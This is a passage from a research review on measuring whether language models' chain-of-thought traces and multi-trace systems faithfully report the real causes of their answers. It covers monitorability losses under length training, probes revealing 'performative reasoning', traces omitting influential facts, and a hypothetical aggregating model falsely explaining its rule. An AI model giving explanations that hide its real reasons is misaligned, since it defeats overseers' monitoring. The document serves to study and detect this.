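| Qwen3-4B | 32.7% to 24.6% | Unchanged or slightly higher | 0.87 to 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8% to 30.6% | At most 0.08 lower | More than 0.2 lower |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4% to 21.5% | At most 0.08 lower | More than 0.2 lower, at 0.49 |

The results on the two Qwen models show that neither score can replace the other. On Qwen3-4B, the same training lowered NSG but left the influence of the user's views just as visible. On Qwen3-8B, NSG stayed about the same while the medical remarks became much harder to detect.

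Most of the loss in NSG came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. If a model gives its most common answer only 85% of the time, no explanation can raise a predictor's accuracy above 85%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each related question to find this ceiling, and estimated that its fall accounted for more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings. Changes in NSG correlated strongly with changes in consistency (ρ = 0.87) but only weakly with changes in length (ρ = 0.46).

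In one example, the original Olmo3-7B named glucose as the deciding factor for diabetes and almost always answered accordingly. After training with a 1,000-token target, its traces still emphasised glucose, but it answered yes for about half of the patients with prediabetic levels and a quarter of those with normal levels. NSG on that dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

Voting should have the opposite effect, since it makes answers more consistent. The prediction score could therefore rise under voting even if the system published the same explanations.

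Where monitorability fell, it tended to fall further the more training had shortened the traces relative to the original model's (ρ = 0.68). Absolute length was a poor predictor: Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B under ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. Some models stopped mentioning the remark, while others mentioned it as confirmation of a medical argument instead of as the reason for the answer. Qwen3-4B's share of traces of the second kind rose from 11% to 37%.

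Other evidence on shortening is mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite one study that found no consistent effect of a word-count penalty on monitorability, and another that found reduced monitorability in toy tasks. Their own experiments used small models and did not include long agentic tasks. Training also changes a model's weights, unlike a combining rule, so these results cannot predict the effect of voting or search. They do show that a study of either should use more than one kind of metric.

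### How to compare techniques fairly

The following design combines known methods, but nobody has yet applied it to all four techniques. A study should use the same model, questions, sampling settings and planted changes for all four. Voting and best-of-n can also share the same stored traces, so that only the combining rule differs. Tree search and debate need their own traces because these techniques affect what the model writes. The study should group questions by difficulty, measured on separate single traces, and report each technique's faithfulness results and accuracy for each group.

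To control for compute, a vote over 16 traces of 1,000 tokens should be compared with both an ordinary single trace of 1,000 tokens and a single trace of 16,000. The longer trace matches the vote's token count but might score differently because of its length. Using both baselines separates the effect of combining traces from the effect of using more tokens. The token count should include discarded branches and the tokens that scorers and aggregators use.

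Each system also needs its own unaltered re-runs. To calculate the uncertainty, researchers should resample whole questions with all their traces, because traces for the same question tend to succeed or fail together. Angdembay and colleagues found that this barely widened their intervals, but they had only about four traces per question, each from a different model. With 16 traces from one model on each of 100 questions, and a correlation of 0.5 between traces for the same question, the 1,600 traces give only about as much precision as 188 independent ones (1,600/8.5).

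A difference of five percentage points takes a large study to detect. Suppose the true rates are 30% and 35%, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each technique answers different questions, each needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.35 \times 0.65)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}370$$

questions, where 7.84 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$. With 100 questions each, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 19 points. Using the same questions for both techniques helps. If the two techniques have different outcomes on a share *d* of the questions, the number needed is

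$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(d - 0.05^2)}{0.05^2},$$

or about 780 when *d* is 25%. McNemar's test, which Young used to compare judges on the same traces, suits this kind of paired result.

Subtracting the re-run change rate adds more noise. Suppose a planted mistake changes 35% of one system's answers and 30% of the other's, and both have a re-run change rate of 10%. Suppose also that the difference between the systems varies across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. With *K* altered and *K* unaltered runs per question for each system, the number of questions is roughly

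$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(0.04 + 0.6175/K)}{0.05^2},$$

where 0.04 is the variance between questions and 0.6175 is the combined variance of the four kinds of run.

| *K* | Questions needed | System runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,060 | 8,240 |
| 10 | 320 | 12,800 |
| 50 | 165 | 33,000 |

One run of each kind uses the least compute but needs more questions than many benchmarks contain. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so ten runs of each kind could detect a difference of about six points but not five. If both systems sample 16 traces per answer, 12,800 runs produce about 205,000 traces. These figures cover the whole question set, and a claim about one difficulty group needs about as many questions in that group alone.

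Disclosure scores need even more runs, because they count only the answers that the hint changed. If a hint changes 20% of answers, collecting 1,370 changed answers takes about 6,850 hinted runs for each technique. The hint may also change answers on different questions for each technique, so the study should report how often it changed each technique's answers and repeat the comparison on the questions where it changed the answers of both.

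## What can a metric be checked against?

To check a faithfulness metric, researchers need cases where they know the real reason for the answer. They usually don't know this for a trained model, so, as *SIFT* (2026) notes, they have to approximate the truth by constructing cases or asking experts to audit traces. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore treats the existing metrics as proxies.

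Combining traces changes the problem because researchers can then know part of the process exactly. If a program counts five answers and returns the most frequent, its code and log show why it returned answer B rather than C. The model calls, including those of a scorer or an aggregating model, remain opaque. Researchers can therefore check a metric for counting, ranking or pruning against an exact standard, but they need a substitute standard for a metric of a model's own contribution.

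### Labels from human annotators

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the benchmark that Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi later analysed in *Two Regimes*. Its traces come from four models answering questions in logic, mathematics, biomedicine and general facts. Two experts in language-model reasoning read each question, trace and answer, and labelled the trace faithful or unfaithful. They discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not settle. Their final agreement (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.81 and 0.97, far higher than that among Shin's raters. However, discussing and discarding cases raises the figure, so it does not show how often two people would agree independently.

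The annotators could not see the model's computation, so they judged faithfulness from the text. They attributed 42% of the unfaithful cases to post-hoc justification and 58% to breaks in the reasoning, such as skipped steps. One question was what "coma" originally stood for. The trace gives the word's origin as the Greek for deep sleep and ends with the correct answer, that it did not stand for anything. The annotators labelled the trace unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, although the printed steps contain no obvious reversal. Even a real reversal would be a flaw in the text, not evidence that the model reached its answer in another way.

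Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the internal reasoning cannot be observed, and describe the visible signs as practical substitutes. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings still applies.

The benchmark compares the labels with eleven detection methods. For eight of them, the table averages the published kappas over the logic and mathematics questions, with four models on each type of question.

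| Method | Average kappa | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judging the whole trace | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Language model judging each step | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Added mistakes | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Reworded steps | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Removed steps | 0.09 | −0.08 | 0.41 |
| Shuffled answer options | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| Early answering | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.34 |
| Random guessing | −0.05 | −0.15 | 0.02 |

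On the factual and biomedical questions, kappa ranged from −0.15 to 0.32 for added mistakes and from −0.11 to 0.39 for early answering. In the rewording test, unlike Lanham and colleagues' paraphrasing test, the new wording may distort the meaning, so an unchanged answer counts as evidence that the trace is unfaithful.

The whole-trace judge agrees most closely with the annotators, but it may not be the best at detecting faithfulness. Shen and colleagues' published judging prompt defines unfaithfulness by the same two categories the annotators used, so the high agreement could mean only that a model and two people can apply the same criteria to the same text.

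Low agreement is just as ambiguous. Among right answers, the step-removal score averaged 0.23 for traces that people had labelled faithful and 0.41 for those labelled post-hoc, when the faithful traces should have scored higher. Angdembay and colleagues explain that a model that can really solve a problem recovers the answer when a step is missing, whereas a justification tied closely to one answer doesn't allow this. They conclude that the score measures how tightly the answer is coupled to the text, not what the annotators meant by faithfulness. But if faithfulness is about what produced the answer, tight coupling could be a reason to doubt the labels instead.

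The benchmark's results are least conclusive for traces with wrong answers. No algorithmic metric detectably beat chance on these, but the interval for step removal reached an AUROC of 0.598, so it may do modestly better than chance. The share of unfaithful traces that have wrong answers is also uncertain. Shen and colleagues' paper reports 204 of 389 (52%), but the share is 69% in the released data that Angdembay and colleagues analysed. Until July 2026, the benchmark's documentation also reversed the codes for right and wrong answers, which would have misled anyone who relied on it without checking the data.

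### Models edited to have different reasons

A researcher can try to change a model's reasons instead of asking people to guess them. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created pairs of models that should give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose a researcher edits one model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both should say no when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is then faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second.

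The causal diagnosticity of a metric *F* is how often it gives the faithful explanation the higher score:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(F(e_i^{+}, M_i) > F(e_i^{-}, M_i)\big),$$

where $M_i$ is an edited model, $e_i^{+}$ is the explanation that matches its edit and $e_i^{-}$ is the one that matches the other model's edit. If there are no ties, guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three tasks. In the counting task, the edits move objects between categories without changing the total, for example by making a countertop a fruit and a grape a piece of furniture.

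| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Multi-step, Qwen | Multi-step, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Added mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |

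Zaman and Srivastava write that no metric exceeds 0.5 across all models and tasks. Paraphrasing does, including on a fourth task about analogies, but the difference is statistically significant in only five of eight cases and the highest value is 0.609. On the fact questions, the filler test does very well for Qwen and much worse than guessing for the other model. Wang and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava for the view that filler tokens and early answering are among the most reliable metrics. In these results, from February 2025, that is true only for Qwen on the fact questions, so Wang and colleagues may be citing a later version of the paper.

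The edits do not always work. Zaman and Srivastava checked them by comparing how likely each model was to produce the two explanations, since the faithful one should be more likely. This was true of nearly all the fact questions but fewer than half of the analogies. For the analogies, the explanation labelled faithful may therefore be the wrong one, so a metric's score on them means little.

The comparison of continuous and yes-or-no metrics has a different problem. On the fact questions with Qwen, early answering scored 0.752 in its continuous form and 0.030 in its yes-or-no form. Much of this gap probably comes from ties, which the formula counts as failures. Suppose a metric scores the faithful explanation higher in 3% of pairs, the unfaithful one higher in 1%, and both equally in the rest. Its diagnosticity is 0.03, although it ranks pairs correctly three times as often as incorrectly.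 Counting each tie as half a success would give 0.51.

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by adding facts to the prompt, then wrote explanations based on those edits. On the analogy and counting tasks, models that wrote their own explanations often failed to mention the edit. Edits to the weights gave lower scores, but the metrics' results correlated closely with those from prompt edits (0.90 to 0.96, depending on the task). The method is therefore a good test of whether a metric can identify which fact a model used, but it does not test whether a metric can detect a model that chose its answer before reasoning.

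### Causes that researchers add or remove

Hint tests also rely on a known change. Angdembay and colleagues examined whether such constructed cases resemble traces that people had labelled unfaithful. In one set of constructed cases, they gave a model the correct answer and told it to write a justification. In the other, their hint cases, a model switched to the right answer without mentioning the hint. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations as input, to recognise each kind of trace.

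Probes recognised the instructed justifications in all seven models tested. But on the human-labelled traces, which were available for two of these models, the same probes did no better than chance. Probes trained on the hint cases did somewhat better. For Llama-3.1-8B, their average AUROC was 0.62 on the labelled traces with wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on hints in maths problems failed, while those trained on hints in logic problems gave a positive result in an exploratory test.

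Angdembay and colleagues warn against using instructed justifications to build or test detectors. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants to reproduce the human labels. As a check on faithfulness, however, the comparison could be evidence against either the instructed justifications or the human labels, because the researchers knew that the model had received the answer before it wrote its justification, while the annotators had to infer the order from the text.

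A researcher can also remove a cause that was already in the prompt. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, did this with tasks such as diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 facts about a patient. They sampled up to 2,000 traces with a fact in the prompt and as many without it, then estimated the fact's influence as Lewis-Lim and colleagues did for cues. If including a patient's sex raises accuracy from 40% to 50%, it influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The score is the share of correct traces that use the fact in their reasoning, as judged by a language model, divided by this minimum and capped at 1. If 2% of the correct traces use the patient's sex, the score is 0.02/0.20 = 0.1.

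For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses on average, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never named either as a reason. In these cases the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time without a trace, so it had not settled on the diagnosis before reasoning. Bürger and colleagues also added the missing fact only at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This produced only 7% to 14% of the full effect, which suggests that the facts mostly worked by changing the reasoning.

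This is strong evidence of omission, and it does not depend on an artificial hint. But the test cannot show that a fact had no influence, so a trace that claimed to use all 22 facts would get a perfect score. A researcher could apply the same calculation to a whole system and its published explanation. With 16 traces per answer, the sampling would take about 16 times as much GPU time, and Bürger and colleagues' experiments on single traces already took around 5,000 GPU hours.

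### Measurements inside the model

Probes can also track when a model has its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from the activations at each point in a trace. They also cut the traces short and forced an answer, as in the early-answering test. They gave the same partial text to a separate monitor model, which reported whether the text had reached an answer.

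On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probes often predicted the final answer long before the monitor could find it in the text. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through the options three times, although the probe had predicted its final answer with over 90% confidence from the start. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning and measure it by how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise over the trace. A value near 0 means they rise together.

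| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, DeepSeek-R1's text indicated its answer about as early as the probe did. Traces in which the probe was always confident contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations, realisations and reversals per step as other traces, so such remarks may often reflect real uncertainty. The evidence is mixed on whether they follow shifts in the probe's prediction. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to write a reconsideration after such a shift, but this was not the case on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the written change tended to come before the shift.

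A probe may find information in the activations that the model doesn't use. An early answer could also be tentative, and if the model goes on to check it, the later text is not just for show. Most importantly for faithfulness, these probes predict the model's answer but don't explain why the model gives it. Tracing the computation, as Anthropic did for 36 + 59, addresses the reasons more directly.

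Probes may also need separate validation for each model. Angdembay and colleagues could distinguish faithful from unfaithful wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B, and faithful from unfaithful right answers in Qwen2.5-7B. In both models, a probe trained on one kind of answer did not work on the other. Validated probes could still show how many votes in a majority vote came from calls where the model had settled on an answer before writing much of its reasoning.

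### Is there one true decision process?

Better labels or probes would not remove every difficulty, because some concern what "the true process" means.

An answer can have several true explanations. The coat vote returned B because B had three of the five votes, and also because several calculations led to 48 euros. At a lower level, it returned B because certain weights made certain tokens likely. Bürger and colleagues have to choose among such explanations even for a single trace. A trace that reported every influence would be a transcript of the entire computation, so they require only the key factors, and admit that "key" has no exact definition.

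Measurement is still possible, but it needs a stated convention. Before the test, the researcher can list the components that count and the changes allowed to each. The list may depend on what the reader needs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats such needs under utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals. Once the list is fixed, the score should depend only on how well the explanation matches the system's behaviour.

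Overdetermined answers need a convention too. For a vote, one such convention is the degree of responsibility, which a researcher can calculate from the vote count. Overdetermination is harder to handle inside a model call. Two facts in a patient's record may each be enough for a diagnosis, so removing either one alone changes nothing. With 22 facts, there are 231 pairs to test and more than four million possible combinations. Even after finding a pair whose removal changes the diagnosis, a researcher can measure only whether either fact would have been enough. Telling which one the model used on this occasion requires evidence from inside the model.

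Because answers are sampled at random, a researcher can't tell whether a factor influenced a single answer without adding an assumption. Bürger and colleagues' test can show that a patient's sex influenced at least one in five correct answers, but not which ones. Averages over many answers avoid this problem. For a single answer, the researcher can hold the sampling noise fixed, but the result then depends on which sampler they assume. Chance may also be part of the true explanation. If a model gives B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3, and happens to return C, the trace doesn't need to contain an argument for why C was drawn.

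Some causes outside the text are easy to find because logs record votes and scores. Others contribute to every answer, such as the training data from which the model learned a mistaken rule about percentages, and a convention can treat these as background. But no convention can account for a cause that nobody has thought to test, so a trace may pass every hint and removal test and still omit something. These tests can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but they can show that one is faithful only when the list of causes is complete, as it is for a program that counts votes.

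### A system that secretly switches its rule

That exception suggests a way to test system-level metrics, using a design built from known parts. For each question, an operator stores five traces and randomly picks one of three combining rules: a majority vote, a scorer, or a fixed agent whose answer the system always returns. The choice is logged but hidden from the people and models that calculate the metrics. A good metric should give a better score to an explanation that describes the rule used than to one that describes another rule.

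The most revealing questions are those on which all three rules return the same answer and publish the same trace. The coat example is one if the scorer ranks traces by their first step, because it then picks trace 1 and returns B. The vote also returns B, as does a system that always uses its first agent, and all three can publish trace 1.

Scores computed only from trace 1 and the model that wrote it, such as that call's dependence score, unlearning and legibility, are the same before and after the switch because nothing about the call has changed.

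Influence scores can detect it. Suppose a researcher switches the final answer of one trace at a time between B and C, without changing its first step. In a separate test, the researcher shuffles the scores among the traces. The table shows how often the system's answer changes.

| Rule in force | Trace 1 | Traces 2 and 5 (each) | Traces 3 and 4 (each) | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
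| Scorer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Fixed agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each explanation fully describes its rule, a reader can work out these influences and turn them into claimed weights. The mismatch scores are then as follows.

| Rule described in the explanation | Vote in force | Scorer in force | Fixed agent in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Scorer | 0.67 | 0 | 0.29 |
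| Fixed agent | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0 |

The scorer and the fixed agent are the hardest rules to tell apart. If the researcher left the scores off the list of components, the two rules would look the same, and an explanation that described the wrong one would receive a perfect score of 0.

The mismatch score has an advantage in this test because it requires direct changes to the system's parts. The test is harder for methods that work from outside, such as a judge that reads the explanation or a predictor that guesses the system's answers to related questions. The first agent should disagree with the majority on some of those questions, so that the rules give different answers. The operator could also ask an aggregating model to explain the result without telling it the rule. If the model writes that most attempts agreed when the first agent decided the answer, the operator can confirm from the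 log that the explanation is false.

Causal diagnosticity can summarise the results, with each tie counted as half. A metric that uses only trace 1 would then score exactly 0.5 on questions like the one about the coat. If a metric's true score is 0.6, a study needs about 194 untied pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the metric does better than guessing.

Researchers have already tried parts of this design. Zaman and Srivastava changed a model's reasons while keeping its answer the same, and Qian secretly instructed one agent in a debate to oppose its peer. Both studies changed something within an agent, whereas this design changes how the system uses the agents' answers.

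One test could combine both kinds of change. Suppose one agent is edited to name Berlin as the capital of France and another to name London, so both deny that the capital is Paris. If the system secretly alternates between them, it always answers no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but the correct explanation depends on which agent it used. Provided the edits worked, a metric would have to identify both the agent and the agent's reason.
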